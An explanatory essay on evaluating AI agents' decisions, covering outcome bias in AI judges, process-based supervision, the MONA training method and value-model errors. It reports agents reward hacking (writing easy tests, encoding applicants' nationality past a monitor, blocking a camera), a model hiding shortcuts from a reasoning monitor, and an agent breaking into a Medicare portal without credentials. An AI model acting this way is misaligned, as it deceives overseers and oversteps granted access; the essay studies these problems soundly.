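Asking whether the action helped, with the whole run visible, produced the best agent in both environments. Asking about success with the whole run visible hurt performance in ALFWorld but not in WebShop. The evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. The results-only figures come from another paper, and the averages cover three evaluations of each trained agent, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The percentages imply about 140 ALFWorld test tasks, so the lead of 82.9% over 79.0% is five or six tasks.

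### Why hindsight helped

In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV scored how much each action had helped:

| Action | Run so far visible | Whole run visible |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
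| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

When the whole run was visible, the steps towards heating the mug got much more credit. The correction was incomplete, since putting the cold mug away still scored higher than going to the microwave.

Luck played no part in this, because the goal required a heated mug and a competent judge could have recognised the right steps without seeing the rest of the run. Hindsight made up for JEV's poor foresight, much as waiting a few moves can help a weak chess engine judge a position. JEV has the same weakness when it chooses the actions itself, and completes only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. When it could put an object away too early, it gave only 14.6% of its probability to the step that had to come first. This rose to 77.6% when Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to put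 the object away.

Where luck does matter, grading an action by whether it helped can give the wrong result. Suppose a mug has a 70% chance of being in the cupboard and a 30% chance of being in the drawer. The agent opens the cupboard first, but the mug is in the drawer. Opening the cupboard was still the better choice, even though it didn't help. Over many runs, opening the cupboard first would help 70% of the time and opening the drawer first 30%, so the average scores would rank the two choices correctly. Hindsight scores can therefore be useful for training even though they can be wrong for single decisions.

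Precautions are harder to grade. A test that finds no fault in an agent's work may seem to have contributed nothing, even though it was worth running. An agent trained on scores that give such tests no credit might learn to skip its checks, which was the typical weakness of the lucky passes.

People also find it hard to trace a result back to its causes. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people who played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. After a poor result, the players often failed to identify which decisions had caused it and tended to blame one of the advisers.

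### Cues about the result

An AI judge that sees a good result may overlook the faulty steps that led to it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *AgentLens*, an unrelated paper with the same name, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had a language model review complete runs by coding assistants. Across 15 systems, the model's ratings of the end result correlated at 0.90 with its ratings of avoidable mistakes along the way. Podivilov and colleagues attribute this to general quality, since better assistants tend to do better at everything. But outcome bias would produce the same pattern, because the judge could see how each run ended. The ratings of mistakes correlated less strongly, at 0.69, with the results of automatic checks, which don't depend on the judge's opinion. Rating the mistakes again with the end of each run removed would help separate the two explanations.

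A more direct test points the other way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took pairs of answers that both reached the right result and broke the reasoning in the better one without changing its result. Eight decision models, including JEV, then lowered their probability that this answer was the better one by a median of 0.83. These judges clearly noticed the faulty reasoning. A fault may be harder to notice in an agent's run, where it may be one step in a hundred and the judge has no sound run to compare it with.

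There is stronger evidence that judges follow false statements about the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges complete runs and tools to inspect files, query databases and run code. They then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. False notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

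In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run because the note said some requirements were unmet. For the two Claude models tested, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of such reversals. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

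A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts reduced the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the helpful ones, in which a true note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The warning therefore prevents 13 harmful reversals in every 100 cases where the judge is right and the note is wrong, but it also prevents 18 helpful ones in every 100 cases where the judge is wrong and the note is right. It is worth using only if the first kind of case is at least 1.4 times as common as the second. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the notes, independently, are right 70% of the time, the two kinds make up 24% and 14% of all cases, so the warning helps. If the notes are also right 80% of the time, each kind makes up 16%, and the warning does more harm than good.

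Verdicts on other cases can have a similar effect. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to decide borderline claims, such as refund requests, and showed them three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 42 percentage points. Showing a judge earlier runs with their grades might sway it in the same way.

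### When to hide the result

A judge deciding whether a task succeeded, or why it failed, needs to see the result and the steps that led to it. But to grade a choice by its expected value added, the judge should see only what the agent had seen when it made the choice. Later steps, reviewers' notes and the agent's closing summary can all reveal the result, so removing only the final test report isn't enough.

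Hiding the result from a judge who is unsure of the odds withholds useful evidence. Suppose a judge thinks an action gives either an 80% or a 40% chance of success, and considers both equally likely. The judge should score it at 60%. If the run then succeeds, the 80% estimate becomes more plausible and the score should rise to 67%. If the run fails, the score should fall to 50%. A single result is therefore weak evidence about the choice, and a judge who drops the score to 10% after a failure is overreacting.

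One compromise is to ask the judge twice. The judge first scores the action using only the run so far, and the evaluator records that score. The judge then sees the rest of the run and may change the score only by naming something the agent could have known at the time. In the mug run, the judge could point out that the goal called for a heated mug. In the cupboard example, the judge would have nothing to name, so the score would stay the same. For a luck correction like the ones in poker, the evaluator should use only the first score, because the second depends on what happened later.

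Developers can also measure a judge's outcome bias directly by rerunning an agent from the same point until they have one success and one failure. They then show the judge the same early step with each ending and compare the scores. If they also tell the judge how often the reruns succeeded, one more result adds almost no information, so the two scores should be nearly the same.

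## Training an agent on an overseer's forecast

A wrong grade does more damage when a developer trains the agent on it. Suppose an evaluator overrates one kind of bad step by 0.50, and an agent takes that kind of step 1% of the time. The agent's average grade is only 0.005 too high. But if the developer uses the grades as rewards, the agent learns to take the overrated step whenever it can, and the average error rises towards 0.50. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it.

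Rewarding only final results doesn't avoid the problem, because the measure of the result can also be wrong, as when a coding agent passes a faulty test. Developers have to decide how much to trust the measured results and how much to trust someone's judgement of the steps.

### The case for supervising process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, argued for *process-based* training, which divides a task into steps that people understand and supervises each one directly. *Outcome-based* training instead adjusts a whole system towards whatever produces good final results. For example, a system trained this way to advise a business on hiring and product launches would learn from later profits which decisions look good in hindsight. With process-based training, it would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human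 supervisor, who could use AI tools to examine them.

Their first reason is that many important tasks provide no usable results. Nobody can train a system on the 30-year consequences of a policy, but people can judge whether the steps in an analysis of the policy are sound. Their second reason is safety. Measured results only approximate what people want, and a capable system might find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job.

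Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a system as a whole nearly always gives better results on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced systems built from human-designed parts. The two hope that a process-based system could resist the pressure to train it as a whole by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand. A commenter on the Ought post asked why the people who maintain the system would build in such a rule when they want better results. This objection is strong for tasks with quick, reliable results but much weaker for 30-year forecasts, which have no final measure to train on.

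### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* examines a version of the idea described by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks for a while without access to the internet or people, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. For a small sample of proposals, an auditor judges how good the step looks before anyone carries it out. Training on that judgement changes only how the AI thinks between steps, so the AI gets no reward for what its actions cause in the world.

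Byrnes agrees that process-based supervision solves a real problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might do better at its task by improperly gaining a little money or influence. If nobody noticed, training would reinforce the habit. Process-based supervision prevents that reinforcement, but Byrnes thinks the AI could still develop long-term aims of its own. Expectations about the future help it predict the auditor's verdicts, so training might strengthen a long-term preference that matches the auditor's only in familiar situations.

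Byrnes's stronger complaint is that this training makes the AI less capable. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this question is crucial or a waste of time. Because the AI is optimizing only for the verdict, the auditor has to not just find the proposal reasonable but prefer it to thousands of similar ones that lead nowhere. The AI might also propose buying a $225 laser-safety standard to settle a doubt, and the auditor can't know whether the AI really has that doubt. Byrnes also expects the AI to miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which are good for reasons that people can't follow.

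Byrnes suspects that such an AI couldn't achieve anything significant. But he assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he says his conclusions might not apply to language models. The AI could also explain why the steel's temperature matters, which would give the auditor some of the missing context, but Byrnes expects these explanations to become misleading wherever the auditor can't check them. The loss therefore depends largely on how much easier it is to check a good step than to find one.

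### How MONA works

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is myopic because it trains each action only on that action's own reward. The reward includes the non-myopic approval, which is an estimate of the future by the *overseer*, the evaluator whose scores train the agent.

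1. In state *s*, the agent takes action *a*.
2. The agent gets any immediate reward, r(s, a), such as a point for finishing part of the task.
3. The overseer estimates how far the action improved the agent's future prospects, without seeing what it led to.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of the immediate reward and the overseer's estimate.
5. Rewards for later actions train only those later actions.

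Ordinary reinforcement learning instead credits each action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. If a plan leads to a reward ten steps later, training reinforces its first step even if no one understands the plan. Under MONA, training reinforces the first step only if it brings an immediate reward or the overseer thinks it is promising.

The overseer's estimate can be written as an expected value added. In their theoretical analysis, Farquhar and colleagues set it to the average value of the next state under some policy. Adding the immediate reward gives

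r(s, a) + average of V(s′) = Q(s, a).

Subtracting V(s) from the overseer's forecast for each action gives that action's expected value added and doesn't change how the actions rank. The overseer supplies both the value model and the baseline policy. Luck in later steps doesn't affect the estimate, because the overseer makes it before seeing those steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert from every state, provided the overseer knows exactly how valuable each state is to an expert who takes over from there. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert then finished the task, whereas an imitator would only copy the expert's choice. A MONA agent can therefore become better than the people who supervise it. A real overseer has only rough estimates of these values, so the proof doesn't show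 how well the method works in practice.

### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

Farquhar and colleagues focused mainly on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards for each step. The methods differed only in how much credit earlier actions received for later rewards, so the comparison also shows whether scoring the steps is enough by itself.

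In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. One problem was to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests use such triangles, every test is correct, and a program that always answers "true" passes them all.

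The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the agent's program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set. The total reward for the run is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with this total, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases.

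Across ten training runs with each method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the easy tests and earned more measured reward than agents trained with MONA. But the MONA agents wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests that the agents never saw. The environment was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

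In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did, so an agent could earn more reward by hiding the nationality in the rewrite.

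An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this with almost no penalties. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When her application listed her as Welsh, which meant the loan should be accepted, the agent described her finances favourably in its summary. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on them. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, and it was about as high as an agent could achieve without using nationality.

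The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality through its wording. They think the model already tended not to mention it before this training.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it could deliver two by blocking the camera's view. Delivering two boxes would earn 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 points even if it took all 50 steps allowed, compared with less than 1 point for delivering one.

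Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the original results for agents based on neural networks and adds a small follow-up experiment.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

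The original overseer's estimates came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The 99.9% result therefore shows that MONA works with an excellent overseer, but not that developers can find one for a harder task. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the estimates in a simpler version of the agent, the agent had to count rewards from several steps ahead to do the task reliably, but counting them from too many steps ahead brought back the camera trick.

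Heath replaced the exact overseer with two models trained on sample runs. One predicted the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of the camera trick, and the agent's reward was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never used the trick, but it also usually failed at the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have had time to learn either behaviour. Heath's overseer also learned from examples of the trick, whereas MONA is meant to prevent tricks that nobody has recognised.

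### Why the overseer shouldn't use the results

A more accurate estimate of future reward can make MONA less safe. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the judge of the rewritten application with a test of its usefulness. A copy of the model that was no longer being trained made the loan decision from the rewrite, and the agent received that decision's score as its reward. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite, and the copy responded to the hints.

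Process reward models often learn from similar reruns. If the final reward is flawed, the reruns correctly show that a hack earns more reward, so training on them pushes the agent towards the hack. MONA prevents multi-step hacks only if the overseer judges whether a plan makes sense, without measuring how much reward it eventually earns.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers. The safest predicts how a person would finish the task after the agent's action, and approves the action if it would help that person. This is restrictive because the person must know how to finish the task. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action is to the agent, since evaluating a plan is easier than making one. A prediction market could evaluate more difficult plans, but its traders might notice the hidden nationalities and correctly forecast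 a high score. At the other end of the range, the overseer watches the whole run and adds up the real rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What MONA gives up

MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary agents in the coding and loan environments, but much of the difference was reward that the designers didn't want them to earn. On other tasks, MONA could also keep an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues agree with Byrnes that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In 2025, they advised against using it for the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and fix those systems' hacks. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't follow.

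MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks. In the coding environment, the agent could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. It could also mislead the overseer about the value of its next action. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Even then, an agent may occasionally carry out a longer hack by chance if each step looks good to the overseer, though training gives it no reason to search for one.

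### Shaping cancels the overseer's errors

An older method also rewards progress along the way, but without letting the evaluator's errors change the best way to act. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can add a certain kind of reward to every step without changing which policy is best. The method is called *potential-based shaping*, and the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

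γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The *potential* Φ can be any value model, even an inaccurate one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the discount factor. When γ = 1, the extra reward is the realised value added, measured with Φ. The proof uses the same cancellation that occurs when value added is summed over a game.

1. In a run from s₀ to s_T, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so the discounted extra rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
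2. The developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀).
3. All policies start from s₀, so shaping changes their totals by the same amount and the best one stays the best. The same argument works from any later state.

The proof requires the agent to count all the rewards to the end of the run. Suppose an agent has to book a flight and can use either the airline's site or a comparison site. The three states are the start and the two sites, and a booking earns one point at the end. The true chance of success is 80% on the airline's site and 50% on the comparison site. The overseer's value model wrongly gives 0.40 and 0.70, and gives the start 0.60. With γ = 1, the rewards are:

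| | Airline's site | Comparison site |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for choosing the site | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 |
| Extra reward when the task ends | 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 | 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 |
| Average reward for booking | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Total for the whole run | +0.20 | −0.10 |

With shaping, the agent compares the totals and correctly chooses the airline's site. Each total equals that site's true chance of success minus 0.60, so the overseer's errors cancel out. Under MONA, only the top row trains the choice of site, so the agent chooses the comparison site and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 80%. The overseer gives the same scores for choosing a site under both methods, but only shaping lets later rewards correct them.

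Other step scores don't have this protection, even when the agent adds up its rewards over the whole run. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that every action with the highest expected total of step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. Shaping always meets this condition. A score based only on the latest step can fail it, for example by leaving out earlier evidence that changes what the agent should do next.

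MONA has an advantage when the final reward is wrong. Suppose the airline's site often shows a confirmation page even though the payment has failed, and the reward counts every confirmation as a booking. The recorded success rate is still 80%, but the agent books only 30% of the flights. With shaping, the agent still prefers the airline's site. Under MONA, it uses the comparison site and books 50%, even if nobody has discovered the false confirmations. If the overseer had learned to predict the recorded reward, however, they would give the airline's site 0.80, and MONA would no longer protect against the error. MONA is therefore the better choice when developers trust the overseer more than the final reward, and shaping is better in the opposite case.

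### When training changes what the agent shows

Flawed process scores can badly misdirect training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that process scores could rise above 0.9 while true accuracy stayed below 4%.

Google found a different problem by accident and reported it in October 2026 alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

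Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by how often the reasoning discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem had more than halved.

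Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, because shortcuts can become more common during training anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

MONA would not have helped if the model wrote its reasoning and its solution in a single step, because the overseer would still have rewarded a solution with a well-hidden shortcut. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts, then fix the task or test that rewards them.

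## How errors in the value model reach the grade

A wrong grade can mislead people even if no developer trains an agent on it. An expected-value grade is the difference between two estimates, so its accuracy depends on how their errors combine. Some large errors cancel out in the subtraction, but errors too small for ordinary tests of the value model to detect can cause a good decision to be graded as bad, or a bad one as good.

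### A backup before a migration

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's database to a new server by a deadline, and it can make a backup first or skip it. Skipping the backup raises the chance of finishing on time from 95% to 97%, but it also raises the chance of permanently losing the data from 0.01% to 1%. Losing the data costs the company 50 times the value of a completed task.

An evaluator who counts only completed tasks would value skipping at 0.97 and the backup at 0.95, so skipping looks better by 0.02. The full calculation subtracts the expected cost of losing the data:

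- with a backup, 0.95 − 50 × 0.0001 = 0.945
- without one, 0.97 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.47.

Skipping the backup therefore has a decision loss of 0.475, or almost half a completed task each time.

The results rarely show this. Of every 100 agents that skip the backup, about 99 lose nothing and meet the deadline slightly more often than agents that make one. The other agent loses the database and gets all the blame, although it made the same choice.

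### Changing one estimate at a time

The table shows what happens to the verdict when the evaluator gets one thing wrong and everything else right.

| What the evaluator assumes | Value with backup | Value without backup | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 0.945 | 0.470 | Backup, by 0.475 |
| Data loss costs nothing | 0.950 | 0.970 | No backup, by 0.020 |
| The risk of loss is 0.01% either way | 0.945 | 0.965 | No backup, by 0.020 |
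| The risk without a backup is 0.05% | 0.945 | 0.945 | Equal |
| Data loss costs 5 tasks instead of 50 | 0.950 | 0.920 | Backup, by 0.030 |
| A backup cuts the chance of finishing on time to 60% | 0.595 | 0.470 | Backup, by 0.125 |

The verdict stays the same even with some large errors in the value model. The harm from losing the data would have to fall to the value of about two tasks before skipping became the better choice, and a backup would have to lower the chance of finishing on time to below 47.5%.

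The most dangerous mistake is to underestimate the risk of migrating without a backup. The verdict flips if the evaluator puts this risk below 0.05%, a twentieth of its true value. Errors of that size are easy to make with rare events. A team that watches 100 migrations without backups has a 37% chance of seeing no losses. If it then assumes that skipping the backup is as safe as making one, it underestimates the risk by a factor of 100.

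Skipping gains 0.02 tasks and a loss costs 50, so the break-even extra risk is 0.02/50 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. It takes a lot of evidence to show that a risk is this low. If the risk is 0.04% per run, the chance of seeing no losses in *n* runs is 0.9996ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 7,500 runs. A team would therefore need about 7,500 migrations without a backup and without a loss to rule out an extra risk that large with 95% confidence. (If it already knew that the risk with a backup was exactly 0.01%, it could allow a total of 0.05%, and 6,000 runs would be enough.)

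A team can get evidence against skipping much sooner. If the true risk is 1%, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss within 300 runs. A single loss in the first 100 runs should worry the team, because a loss that early would happen less than 5% of the time at the break-even risk.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the evaluator's estimate for each option is its true value Q plus an error *e*. The estimated gap between options *a* and *b* is then

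[Q(a) + e(a)] − [Q(b) + e(b)] = [Q(a) − Q(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)].

When an evaluator compares two options, only the difference between the errors in their estimated values affects the result. An evaluator who underrates every migration by 0.10 still gets the right gap, because the constant error cancels. But an evaluator who ignores data loss overrates backing up by 0.005 and skipping the backup by 0.50. The difference between these errors, 0.495, makes skipping look 0.02 better than backing up when it is actually 0.475 worse.

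An error that varies from state to state doesn't cancel either. For example, the soccer model that didn't include the fast winger's speed undervalued having the ball in the corner more than having it in midfield.

Random errors can also reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose one option is truly better by one percentage point, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, and the evaluator ranks the wrong option higher about 36% of the time. If the true gap were five points, this would happen about 4% of the time.

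The evaluator is less likely to rank two options in the wrong order when the errors in their estimated values are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, it would misrank options one point apart 13% of the time instead of 36%. Scoring both options with the same model therefore helps, as does testing them under the same simulated conditions where possible.

These random errors matter more for assigning blame than for choosing. An agent that always picked the higher-scoring option would lose an average of 0.36 points when the true gap between the options was one point. Its average loss would not exceed about half a point at any gap, because the scores rarely rank the worse option higher when the gap is large. But an evaluator who used the same scores to grade agents that had chosen correctly would wrongly fault 36% of them when the gap was one point.

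Refitting the model on resampled data, as analysts have done for fourth downs, would reveal its random errors but not its failure to penalize data loss.

### The best score is usually too high

Suppose an agent has eight equally good options, and the evaluator's score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. The option with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error. That error averages 1.4 standard deviations, so the evaluator overrates the option by about 2.8 points on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It grows with the number of options and reaches about two standard deviations for 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

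The curse also inflates estimates of decision loss, because loss is measured against the highest-scoring option. An agent that picked one of the eight options at random would appear to lose 2.8 points on average, even though its true decision loss is zero. With 30 equally good options, it would appear to lose about four points. An evaluator who lists more alternatives will therefore measure larger losses even if the agent's choices are no worse.

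The overstatement is smaller when one option is clearly best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, calculated its size for three options with evenly spaced true values, measuring all distances in standard deviations of the error.

| True gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best option | Average overstatement of the option picked |
|---|---|---|
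| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Their original paper gave the overstatement at a gap of 1 as only 0.22 because of an error in their simulation. They corrected it after a reader pointed it out.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the mistake is believing the highest score, not picking the option that has it. Gelman also shows how this mistake spreads through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which the value of an early choice depends on later ones. An evaluator who takes the highest estimate at every later choice and then averages will overestimate the value of the whole tree.

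The curse can therefore affect the grades of an AI agent's earlier steps. Suppose one step leads to a state with eight options, another leads to a state with only one, and every option is worth 0.60. With errors of 0.02, an evaluator who values each state by its highest-scoring option would give the first state about 0.63 on average and the second 0.60. The first step would get a better grade only because the evaluator had more estimates to choose from.

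One remedy is to pick the best option with one set of estimates and then estimate its value with a fresh set. Smith and Winkler, and Gelman and two colleagues a year later, used a Bayesian remedy, which combines each score with what the evaluator already knew about how much such options usually differ. Suppose the options' true values have a standard deviation of one point and the scores' errors have a standard deviation of two points. The evaluator should then keep only 1²/(1² + 2²) = one-fifth of each score's distance from the average, so an option that scores five points above average is probably only about one point better than average.

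Shrinking scores toward the average can also change the ranking if some scores are more reliable than others. An option that scores three points above average with an error of one point keeps half its lead, or 1.5 points, so it ranks above the option that scored five points with an error of two.

### Calibration and ranking

Developers often check whether a value model is *calibrated*, meaning that its forecasts match the results on average. But a calibrated model can still rank the options within a run poorly.

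Suppose agents make backups in half of all migrations, so the overall rate of data loss is the average of 0.01% and 1%, or 0.505%. A model that forecasts a 0.505% risk for every migration is perfectly calibrated. But it subtracts the same 50 × 0.00505 ≈ 0.25 from both options, so skipping the backup again scores 0.02 higher.

Standard tests may not detect this kind of error. A calibration chart that sorts forecasts into ten equal bands would put 0.01% and 1% in the same band. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, barely distinguishes them either. For runs without a backup, the correct forecast of 1% scores 0.0099 on average, while the 0.01% forecast that reverses the verdict scores 0.0100, only about 1% worse.

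The *logarithmic score* is a better test for rare harms. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over many runs. Here it is 0.056 for the correct forecast and 0.092 for the wrong one, which is 65% worse.

A model can also be accurate for past choices and wrong for new ones. Suppose agents had skipped backups only on small, simple databases, where the risk of loss was 0.03%. A model fitted to these runs would value skipping at 0.97 − 50 × 0.0003 = 0.955, which is better than 0.945 for a backup. That forecast is correct for those databases, but it becomes much too high if agents start skipping backups on large databases, where the risk is 1%. Training an agent on the model's scores encourages this kind of change.

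Conversely, a badly calibrated model can still rank options perfectly. If a model halves every value, it gives the backup 0.47 and skipping 0.24, which are both wrong but in the right order. To check the ranking, the evaluator needs cases where agents tried different options from the same state, which usually means rerunning the agents in a simulator.

### A procedure for grading an agent's decision

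An evaluator has to decide what a good decision would be before grading one. Helzner (2026) argues this in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, using the example of an AI system that routes insurance claims to ordinary handling or specialist review. Labels based on results partly reflect luck, and two experts might label the same claim differently. Helzner recommends also asking whether the system's choices follow a stated standard, such as maximising expected utility.

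With expected value as the standard, the evaluator could grade a decision in six steps.

1. Save what the agent knew when it chose, including its instructions, its permissions and everything its tools had returned. Leave out everything that happened later.
2. List the realistic options, including asking a person and stopping, and fix this list before scoring anything. In the backup example, the agent could also have asked for a later deadline.
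3. Price the harms as well as the success, in the same unit. The people who would bear a harm should have a say in its price, because a developer might think a lost database costs five tasks when its owner would say 50.
4. Give a range for each estimate, and find the break-even values at which the verdict would change.
5. Withhold the verdict if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.
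6. Compare the grades with later results over many runs. As with luck correction in poker, fix the value model before seeing the results it will be tested on.

Withholding a verdict requires some care, because not knowing the risk can itself be a good reason to make a backup. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether skipping the backup adds a full percentage point to the risk of loss or nothing. To maximize expected value, it should average the two possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The break-even extra risk is 0.04 percentage points, so the agent should make the backup if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that skipping is dangerous. An evaluator can therefore call skipping a mistake without knowing the true risk, unless the agent's information could reasonably have led it to put that chance below 4%.

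The comparison in step 6 can reveal errors that no single run would show. If the model estimates the risk of a loss without a backup at 0.01%, it predicts an average of 0.1 losses in 1,000 such runs and a less than 0.5% chance of two or more. At the true risk of 1%, about ten of those runs would end in a loss, and the evaluator would soon know that the model was wrong.

Developers can learn this without losing real databases by breaking a rare risk into parts and testing each part separately. Suppose the 0.01% risk with a backup comes from a 1% chance that the migration corrupts the data and a 1% chance that the backup then fails to restore it. The developers could deliberately corrupt 300 test databases and expect to see about three failed restores. In ordinary use, they would need about 30,000 migrations with backups to expect three losses. This works only if the deliberate faults resemble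 the real ones.

Another test doesn't need results. Helzner suggests checking whether choices respond to changes in probabilities and consequences as the standard requires. A developer could give the agent the same migration twice, once with no other copy of the data and once with a recent, verified copy. An agent that skips the backup both times isn't taking the risk into account.

### The Medicare portal breach

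A 2026 case shows why an evaluator should judge an agent's conduct separately from the harm it does. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

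OpenAI's security team later told the Australian agency in charge of the portal that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had used this to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted data.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The information the agent took has since become public anyway, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

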